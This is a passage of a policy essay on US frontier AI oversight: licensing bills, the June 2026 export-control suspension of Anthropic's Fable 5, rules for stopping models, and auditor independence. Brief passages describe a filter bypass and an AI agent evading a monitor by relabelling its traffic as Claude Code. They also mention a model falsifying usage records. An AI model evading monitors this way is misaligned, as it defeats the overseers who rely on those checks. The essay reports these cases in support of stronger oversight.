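An approval system keeps a model off the market until someone agrees to its release, whereas the disclosure and verification systems let a company release a model while reviewers are still arguing about it. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would, in effect, formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Writing that approach into law could give companies known procedures instead of private negotiations with the White House.

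Requiring approval before release gives the reviewer the most influence when it is most useful, because the company badly wants an answer. This matters especially for models whose weights will be published. It also delays releases, including those of the many models that would have been harmless.

Drug approval is the best-known precedent, but the early American system had a weakness. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market partly by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. A less stubborn reviewer, or one with more applications to review, might have let the deadline pass. In 1962 Congress required the agency to approve each drug before anyone could sell it.

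An AI law with an automatic deadline would have the same flaw. The regulator with 40 evaluators can complete 30 reviews a year. If companies submit 45 models a year and each may go on sale after 60 days without an objection, about 15 models a year will eventually go out unreviewed. Companies could get models onto the market by keeping the regulator busy, without having to persuade it of anything.

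Reviews could miss their deadlines even if there were enough staff to handle the year's total workload. If five companies each submitted a model in the same week, one would have to wait for a free team and would get its answer in week 12, more than three weeks after the 60-day deadline.

Without a deadline, the queue grows and companies have to wait because the government hasn't hired enough reviewers. A compromise is to sort the models first. If two people spent a week screening each of the 45 models, they would use 90 of the regulator's 1,800 person-weeks and leave enough for 28 full reviews. Models that showed no dangerous abilities could go on sale automatically after 60 days. The rest would need explicit approval, however long it took. This would work as long as no more than about 60% of the models needed a full review.

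The comparison with drugs fails in several ways, one of which is that AI models change more often. A pill's chemical formula stays the same after approval, and its maker needs permission for important manufacturing changes, whereas an AI developer may alter a model every few weeks. Companies would delay security fixes and other updates if every change needed a new approval, but if no changes did, a company could win approval for a weak version and make it more capable the following week.

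Drug reviewers also learn more from trials than AI reviewers learn from tests, because patients won't try to cause a side effect that the trials missed, while criminals will search for whatever the AI testers missed.

An AI model can harm the public before release if it escapes or a thief copies it, unlike a drug that stays in its maker's laboratory. Part of the solution could come from drug law, which requires a company to notify the agency before giving an experimental drug to people and normally lets it begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. A similar notice before internal use would let AI regulators check security and monitoring while the model was still confined to a test environment. The SAFE AI Act goes further by requiring tests before internal use.

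The biggest difference between reviewing drugs and reviewing AI models is the time scale. With abilities doubling every four months, the best models would improve almost sixfold in the ten months that the drug agency allows for a standard review. An AI approval review would have to finish in weeks, or start while the developer was still training the model.

### Review before training

A government could step in even earlier by requiring permission to train a model. This would address dangers that arise during training and internal use, and it would spare companies the expense of building models they could never release. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and there would be less worth stealing. This argument is weaker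 the more a country can advance through its own ideas instead of copying.

Before a training run, the reviewer has no model to test. Forecasts of a model's abilities have often been wrong, so an official who relied on one to decide whether to allow the run could easily stop a harmless model or permit a dangerous one. It makes more sense to review what the company has already built, such as its defences against theft, its test environment and its system for monitoring the model. The reviewer could also ask when the company will pause training to run tests, and what results would keep it from continuing.

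The SAFE AI Act would go further, letting CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities is closer to what lawmakers care about, but it is awkward to obey because a company would learn whether a model exceeded the limit only after it had paid for the training. Suppose a company's best model had a time horizon of 100 hours and the limit allowed a doubling every six months. The next model could then reach 200 hours after six months, but at the recent pace of a doubling every four months, it would reach about 283.

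A limit on computation is easier to follow because a company can control its inputs in advance. But a model's abilities can still grow a good deal under such a limit. If the limit let training computation double each year, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability over the same period, progress would equal a fourfold annual increase in computation. CAISI would have to keep adjusting the limit as algorithms improved.

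Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would be simpler to check. If a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months and could do nothing useful during the wait, the delay would slow its progress by roughly 25% to 33%. In practice the company would use some of the time to prepare, so the effect would be smaller. The wait would still give outside evaluators two or three months with each model before it began helping to design its successor, which they rarely get now.

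Review before training should probably start with security and monitoring, where inspectors already know much of what to look for. Limits on growth need better measurements than anyone has yet, but if Congress gave CAISI the power to set them now, it would not need to pass another law in an emergency.

### Which bills have moved

None of the bills for mandatory review has become law, and most have barely advanced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded the July FRONTIER Act's referral to House committees on July 23 and, as of September, no later action. One of the bill's six sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the Hugging Face attack, he also hoped to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

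Other AI bills have done somewhat better. Eleven had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill to give CAISI a basis in law won a unanimous committee vote in June, though it would not require companies to submit to reviews.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors are asking experts and the relevant committees to suggest changes. The MONITOR Act is two days old. Any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan and Schiff get hearings. They will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and so far the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

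## Deciding when to stop a model

None of these bills was law in June 2026, when the US government decided that an AI model already on the market was too dangerous. Officials used export-control powers Congress had given them, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide within hours.

### The June 2026 shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies until August 1 to develop a classified way of measuring models' skill at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not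 authorize mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary review would miss any developer that declined to take part. The order also did not specify what should happen if a model proved dangerous.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, before the framework existed. Fable went to the general public with strong filters against cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between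 Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as claiming that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and said the government had provided only verbal evidence.

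Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Fable had found several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check it.

Officials may have known more than they told the company. A White House official said they had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. At a July hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau, testified that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.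 But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI might still have thought them too weak for such a capable model, but the government has not explained how its evaluation of the risks is consistent with CAISI's reported view of the safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable became available to the public again on July 1.

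### The legal authority and the missing process

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The department can send one without first publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Kessler testified that other agencies had not formally reviewed this letter and did not have to.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but its restrictions applied to foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technology. Neither clearly covers somebody who types a question and receives an answer, because the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing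 as a service outside its export rules.

The government could respond that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay calls this argument weak because the department's guidance does not count potential access to a technology as releasing it. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal theory plausible on its face, but noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. That bill would hardly be necessary if existing law already covered remote access. On June 23 a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to challenge the directive, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

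*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that even if the decision was right, it was a serious problem that the government had to improvise and gave Anthropic no due process. The letter did not explain the government's specific concern, so the company could not know what it had to fix.

### Why critics call it licensing

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did this at the government's request and said it should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

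The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The government was influencing who got a model first and when the public could have it, and companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When asked what would make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

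*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding which organizations could use new models. A White House official denied approving releases, according to the same report. It is fair to call such control licensing in practice, although a company that refused to comply might well win in court.

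The rules for an ordinary licence are public, but the government has kept much of its voluntary framework secret. It finished the framework by August but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. A lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November the government declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

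Outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*. The government has good reason to keep its cyberattack tests secret, but that does not justify hiding the deadlines, the grounds for restricting a model or the way to appeal.

### A rule for stopping

An official deciding whether to stop a model can make two kinds of mistake. Stopping a safe model costs C, the value people lose while they cannot use it. Leaving a dangerous one running costs L. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and leaving it running has an expected cost of p × L. The official should stop the model if:

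p × L > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If stopping a safe model costs $2 billion and leaving a dangerous one running costs $100 billion, the official should stop the model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%. This means stopping some models that are very probably safe.

L should include only the harm that stopping the model would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from other public models, as Anthropic argued in June, stopping it may prevent very little. If withdrawing the model would prevent only 1% of the $100 billion loss, L falls to $1 billion and the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. An official could therefore justify stopping Fable on fairly weak evidence if they thought it gave attackers something new, but not if they accepted Anthropic's comparison. The government should have compared Fable with other public models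 before sending the letter.

### What an alarm is worth

Officials will usually consider stopping a model because a test or a report has raised an alarm. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, about 27%, are dangerous. Most of the alarms are false because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. But 27% is far above the 2% threshold, so the regulator should still stop every flagged model. A model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous and can keep running.

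Without the test, stopping all 1,000 models would cost $1,960 billion, and stopping none would cost $2,000 billion. Stopping only the flagged models would cost $98 billion for the 49 false alarms and $200 billion for the two dangerous models the test missed, a total of $298 billion. The test therefore saves about $1.7 billion per model, far more than an evaluation would cost.

These results depend heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If only 0.1% of models were dangerous, a flagged model would have about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, and the rule would narrowly favour leaving it running.

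A second test helps, but one good result may not be enough. If the second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, a model flagged by both has an 87% chance of being dangerous. A model flagged by the first test that passes the second still has a 3.7% chance, which is above the threshold. It would have to pass a third test to bring the probability down to about 0.4%. Tests that share weaknesses would be less informative.

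### Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act

The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the new under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement. An order could be narrow, such as one that blocks certain users or requires a particular safeguard.

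When time is short, the secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time for this. The order must describe the danger and the conditions for ending the restriction. It lasts at most 45 days.

The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the company can see all the information behind the order, and the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary can choose the hearing officer. No court can review the order until the secretary has made it final, except on constitutional grounds.

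A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only if the secretary has already published methods that bear on the question, so a secretary who never published any would never have to prepare an assessment.

A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. The restriction stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. The company can also ask the secretary to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The secretary has to rescind the order once the company meets the order's conditions or the danger is no longer imminent.

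Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempts them, later models trained largely on its outputs. Without this rule, a company could retrain a banned model slightly and release it under another name. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under this bill, Anthropic would have received the government's evidence and a description of what it had to fix. But if it had requested a hearing on Monday, June 15, the secretary could have waited until July 15 to decide. The June restrictions ended on day 18, so the episode could have ended before the hearing and without any judge examining the evidence.

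The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised measures like the June letter. Officials might get around the limit by giving a different reason, such as a concern about foreign military intelligence, and a court would have to decide whether that was their real reason.

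Representative Ted Lieu's shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is another attempt to give the government a clear power to act. The Center for American Progress considers this bill and the FRONTIER Act early efforts that need more work. It wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn the decision.

### Who has to prove what

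Anthropic's October draft would make the government prove its case in court first, while approval systems such as the MONITOR Act put the burden of proof on the company. Rasser proposes a new security review agency that could order temporary measures after a 72-hour review. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout.

| Approach | Who decides first | What the government must show | When a judge can review it |
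|---|---|---|---|
| June directive | Commerce Department | No detailed evidence in the letter | After the stop, if somebody sues |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce secretary | A preliminary judgement, then "adequate evidence" if the company requests a hearing | Only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Commerce secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | After the order |
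| Anthropic's draft | A court | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | Before the stop |
| Rasser's proposal | Review agency | An independently validated finding within 30 days | After the order |

Courts reviewing an agency's decision for arbitrariness ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. A judge can uphold the decision without agreeing with it, so this standard favours the government. In an ordinary civil case, by contrast, the side with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not.

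If the government had to prove by that civil standard that a model was dangerous, it could not stop the flagged model, which has a 27% chance of being dangerous. Yet the expected cost of leaving that model running is about $27 billion, while the expected cost of stopping it is about $1.5 billion. A 50% threshold makes sense only if stopping a safe model costs as much as leaving a dangerous one running. The stricter "clear and convincing" standard, which lawyers often put at around 75%, would make sense only if stopping a safe model cost three times as much as leaving a dangerous one running.

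Lawmakers can avoid this problem by defining how large a risk justifies a stop. For example, a law could require the government to prove, by the ordinary civil standard, that the chance of serious harm was above 2%. The government would still need good evidence, but it would not have to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. The July FRONTIER Act sets no such number. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so two secretaries with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions.

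The government should also need stronger evidence the longer a restriction lasts. Restricting a model for a few days based on a credible report is reasonable if testers use that time to check the report. After a month, the government should have its own test results and be ready to defend them before a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may have to wait 45 days before it can go to court, which is too long given that Rasser's proposed agency would check the original claim in three days.

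Rasser thinks a 72-hour review is realistic because the agency would check one specific claim against tests it had run before release. His proposal also matches the remedy to the danger. A minor way around the filters might require only a fix and closer monitoring, while a more serious one could lead to narrower access.

For such a system, regulators need an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring each bypass by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first criterion matters most to the decision rule because it affects how much harm a stop would prevent. A regulator should calculate the scores itself, since a developer has good reason to score a bypass of its own model as minor.

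### The limits of a stop order

A government can enforce an order only against people it can reach. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. They would not stop a foreign company that had already downloaded the model's weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) adds that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the useful time to issue an order is before publication.

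The government has legal authority over a company's internal use of a model, but that use is hard to observe. Customers notice immediately when a public service goes down, whereas an inspector in a busy data center cannot tell which model is running on the chips. The company's records would show which model was running, unless the staff or the model had falsified them. The FRONTIER Act has large penalties for disobeying an order, but its section on emergency orders does not provide for inspectors. The department could order an extra assessment by a licensed verifier, but only at a company in the highest tier. Evaluators already working inside the company would have a better chance of noticing a violation.

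Stopping internal use can also make it harder to fix the model. Rozenshtein points out that restricting foreign employees' access to the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An order should normally let a small, named group keep working on the model in a secure environment.

The most visible reason to hesitate is that suddenly stopping a model can hurt customers who did nothing wrong. Legion LegalTech told the court that losing access was threatening its business, according to Rasser. CEPA argues that the June shutdown, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, hurt cyber defenders. A regulator could reduce this harm by requiring developers to keep an older, safer model ready as a replacement. If this halved the cost of stopping a safe model from $2 billion to $1 billion, the threshold for stopping a model would fall from about 2% to 1%, and the government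 could act on weaker evidence.

The threshold for stopping a model rises if a government waits while more people come to depend on the model. The government may be one of the customers. On June 5 President Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the cost of stopping a safe model grew from $2 billion to $20 billion, the threshold would rise to about 17%. At $40 billion it would be about 29%, and the flagged model with a 27% chance of being dangerous would stay in use.

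## Keeping the reviewers independent

Officials whose agencies rely on a model have a reason to believe a reassuring report about it. Reviewers may also have reasons to write one, especially if the company pays them or decides whether they can review its models again.

### How a reviewer comes to serve the company

The most familiar threat to reviewers' independence is being paid by the companies they review. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles concluded that auditors of carbon offsets, which are credits companies buy to make up for their emissions, cannot vouch for projects when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that Coglianese and Giles blamed unconscious bias as well as money, so even honest auditors are at risk of bias. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing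 Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) recommends assigning auditors independently instead.

A reviewer may also hope to work for the company. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts who took jobs with companies they rated had given those companies unusually favourable ratings shortly before leaving. The risk is high in AI because so few people can do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialist evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

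Evaluators who take no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR accepted no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but it would need the company's agreement to do another. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators in this position may soften their criticism. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

It is harder to notice when reviewers rely on the company's explanations. A reviewer who cannot repeat an experiment has to accept the engineers' account of it, including their reasons for not measuring something. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act needs contemporaneous records, which companies make as events happen. If staff wrote a dated note explaining why they dropped a test, for example, a reviewer could compare it with the explanation they gave six months later.

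Government reviewers face pressure from politicians, who may want to spare a company or punish it. President Nixon tried both with antitrust law. In April 1971 he ordered the Justice Department to abandon an appeal against the conglomerate ITT, though he soon backed down. White House tapes also recorded him discussing threatening television networks with antitrust suits because he disliked their coverage. An official who could block a frontier model would have similar power over an AI company.

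### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of its safety checks. From 2009, Boeing chose which of its own staff would act for the agency. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. FAA officials agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had extended it to low-speed flight. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded them three days after the second crash.

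After investigating the crashes, a House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the Boeing employees who answered a 2016 company survey about this work said they had felt undue pressure. It also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the plane's rudder cables.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, restricting delegation of new safety-critical features, and penalizing managers who interfere. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganization had made interference and retaliation harder but had not ruled them out. In January of that year, a fuselage panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out four bolts. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing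 cause. This was a manufacturing failure, while the 2020 reforms dealt mainly with design approval.

In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificates for individual 737 MAX planes. In September 2025 it returned some of this work, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternating weeks. This lets the agency compare Boeing's decisions with its own, which it could not do when it delegated the whole task.

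### Credit ratings before 2008

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The agencies then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. A bank selling mortgage securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that offered the highest rating.

The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

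In 2010 Congress created an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine credit rating agencies every year, and required the agencies to recheck ratings by analysts who had left to work for the issuer. The Senate had voted to have a board assign agencies to the riskiest kinds of securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. The SEC never adopted it, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

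The Dodd-Frank Act made credit ratings more cautious without making them more accurate. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) found that rating agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings after the law passed. Similarly, a reviewer of AI companies who feared punishment only for missing a danger might object to everything, which would be as unhelpful to officials as approving everything.

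### Private or government reviewers

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations to carry out most audits under public standards. They argue that governments struggle to retain enough experts and keep up with AI, and that dividing the work stops any one body from controlling oversight. The government would accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would inspect their work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has done for financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could gain from a larger market for audits. Their concern about government expertise is still reasonable.

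Accounting's professional association set up an earlier oversight board, which later voted to dissolve itself. According to the board's explanation, quoted in a CFA Institute letter, a cut-off in its funding contributed, but the immediate cause was that the SEC had privately negotiated a new system with the profession and the five largest firms. An AI equivalent would need its own funding and a basis in law.

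Like Fathom, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers for their flexibility. But a competitive market needs more than a handful of customers. Brundage and colleagues write that, in other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may threaten the firm's independence. If a specialist verifier worked only for the five largest developers and charged them equally, each would supply 20% of its revenue.

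A firm with other business could depend less on any one developer. At the staffing levels in the earlier example, two reports a year on one developer would take about five people and cost around $2.4 million. To keep that client below 15% of its revenue, the firm would need to earn more than $16 million a year. Large accounting firms easily earn that much, but they may know less about AI and may also want to sell the developer consulting services.

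While there are so few developers, the government has a good case for testing the most dangerous abilities itself, since its evaluators can use classified information and compare companies. Private auditors could do more of the reviews of security and management, where established firms already have experience. Government evaluators and private auditors could then check some of each other's findings, making it harder for a company or an administration to control the result.

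### How much an audit can establish

An audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead readers about the company. For example, auditors might approve a well-protected public model without learning that staff use a more capable one with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know what the auditors could have missed.

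| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Logs, safety documents, staff from several teams, and models without safeguards | Hidden projects and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
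| 3. High | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, they repeat some of its tests and check whether staff followed the written rules. The fourth and highest level is meant to detect deliberate deception even by a well-funded company, and could help verify an agreement between the United States and China. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second, for now, for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, the third level was very difficult and the fourth infeasible in January 2026, though both might become possible during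 2027 with heavy investment.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some features of the second level, though Anthropic could refuse METR's requests. A law that requires only "an audit" could let a company buy the cheapest level, so the law should specify which level it requires.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, such as senior alignment researchers. The evaluators would normally work in the company's offices. The company would have to give a specific reason for denying a request for information.

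The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluators would have editorial control, so it could not remove a finding merely because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would also state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body. As the system matured, concerns still unresolved would go to the government.

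METR's three-week trial at Anthropic shows why employee-like access is useful. METR found that one monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An AI agent could avoid the monitor by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. An outsider testing the model through its public interface would have had little chance of finding this.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

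Working inside a company can also make evaluators too sympathetic to it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Staff told him that examiners had become too deferential to the banks, and one said this began within three weeks of an examiner starting the job. Embedded evaluators should therefore have managers outside the company who can challenge their conclusions and move them to other work.

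### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump has called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

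The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until February 12, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force warned companies against reporting incidents late, and a vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a reporting system. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

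The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the task force. Stan reports that each company should form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. It should have minimum standards for those controls by January 31 and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then.

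The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor could also start a month before the company has standards to check. The government has no obvious penalty for a company that misses a date, although the June shutdown may make companies reluctant to miss one. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish what they were allowed to see and what the companies refused to show them.

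### Conflict rules and immunity in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives includes penalties for developers and stricter rules for reviewers. It bars a large developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits tying the auditor's pay to the results. Licensed verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and report their funding sources, and they would lose their licences if they stopped being independent.

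But the bill does not directly apply the auditors' pay rule to verifiers. It leaves the details of verifiers' conflicts of interest to the new under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce secretary would appoint this official. Congress should put the most important rules in the law itself, so that an administration cannot quietly weaken them.

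The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's "willful misconduct" caused it. A verifier that followed its legal duties and the department's rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. If a careless review contributed to a cyberattack that cost $50 billion but injured nobody, the verifier would owe the victims nothing. The bill sets no fines for verifiers either, so the main penalty would be losing the licence.

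This immunity fits poorly with the claim by Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, that verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The case for immunity is that no firm would risk a $50 billion claim for a $2.4 million contract. Rating agencies reacted similarly in 2010, when Congress exposed them to more liability. They refused to let issuers use their ratings in official sale documents, and the market for new asset-backed bonds froze until the SEC waived the requirement to include ratings. A better compromise would make negligent verifiers liable up to a fixed limit, such as ten times their yearly fee.

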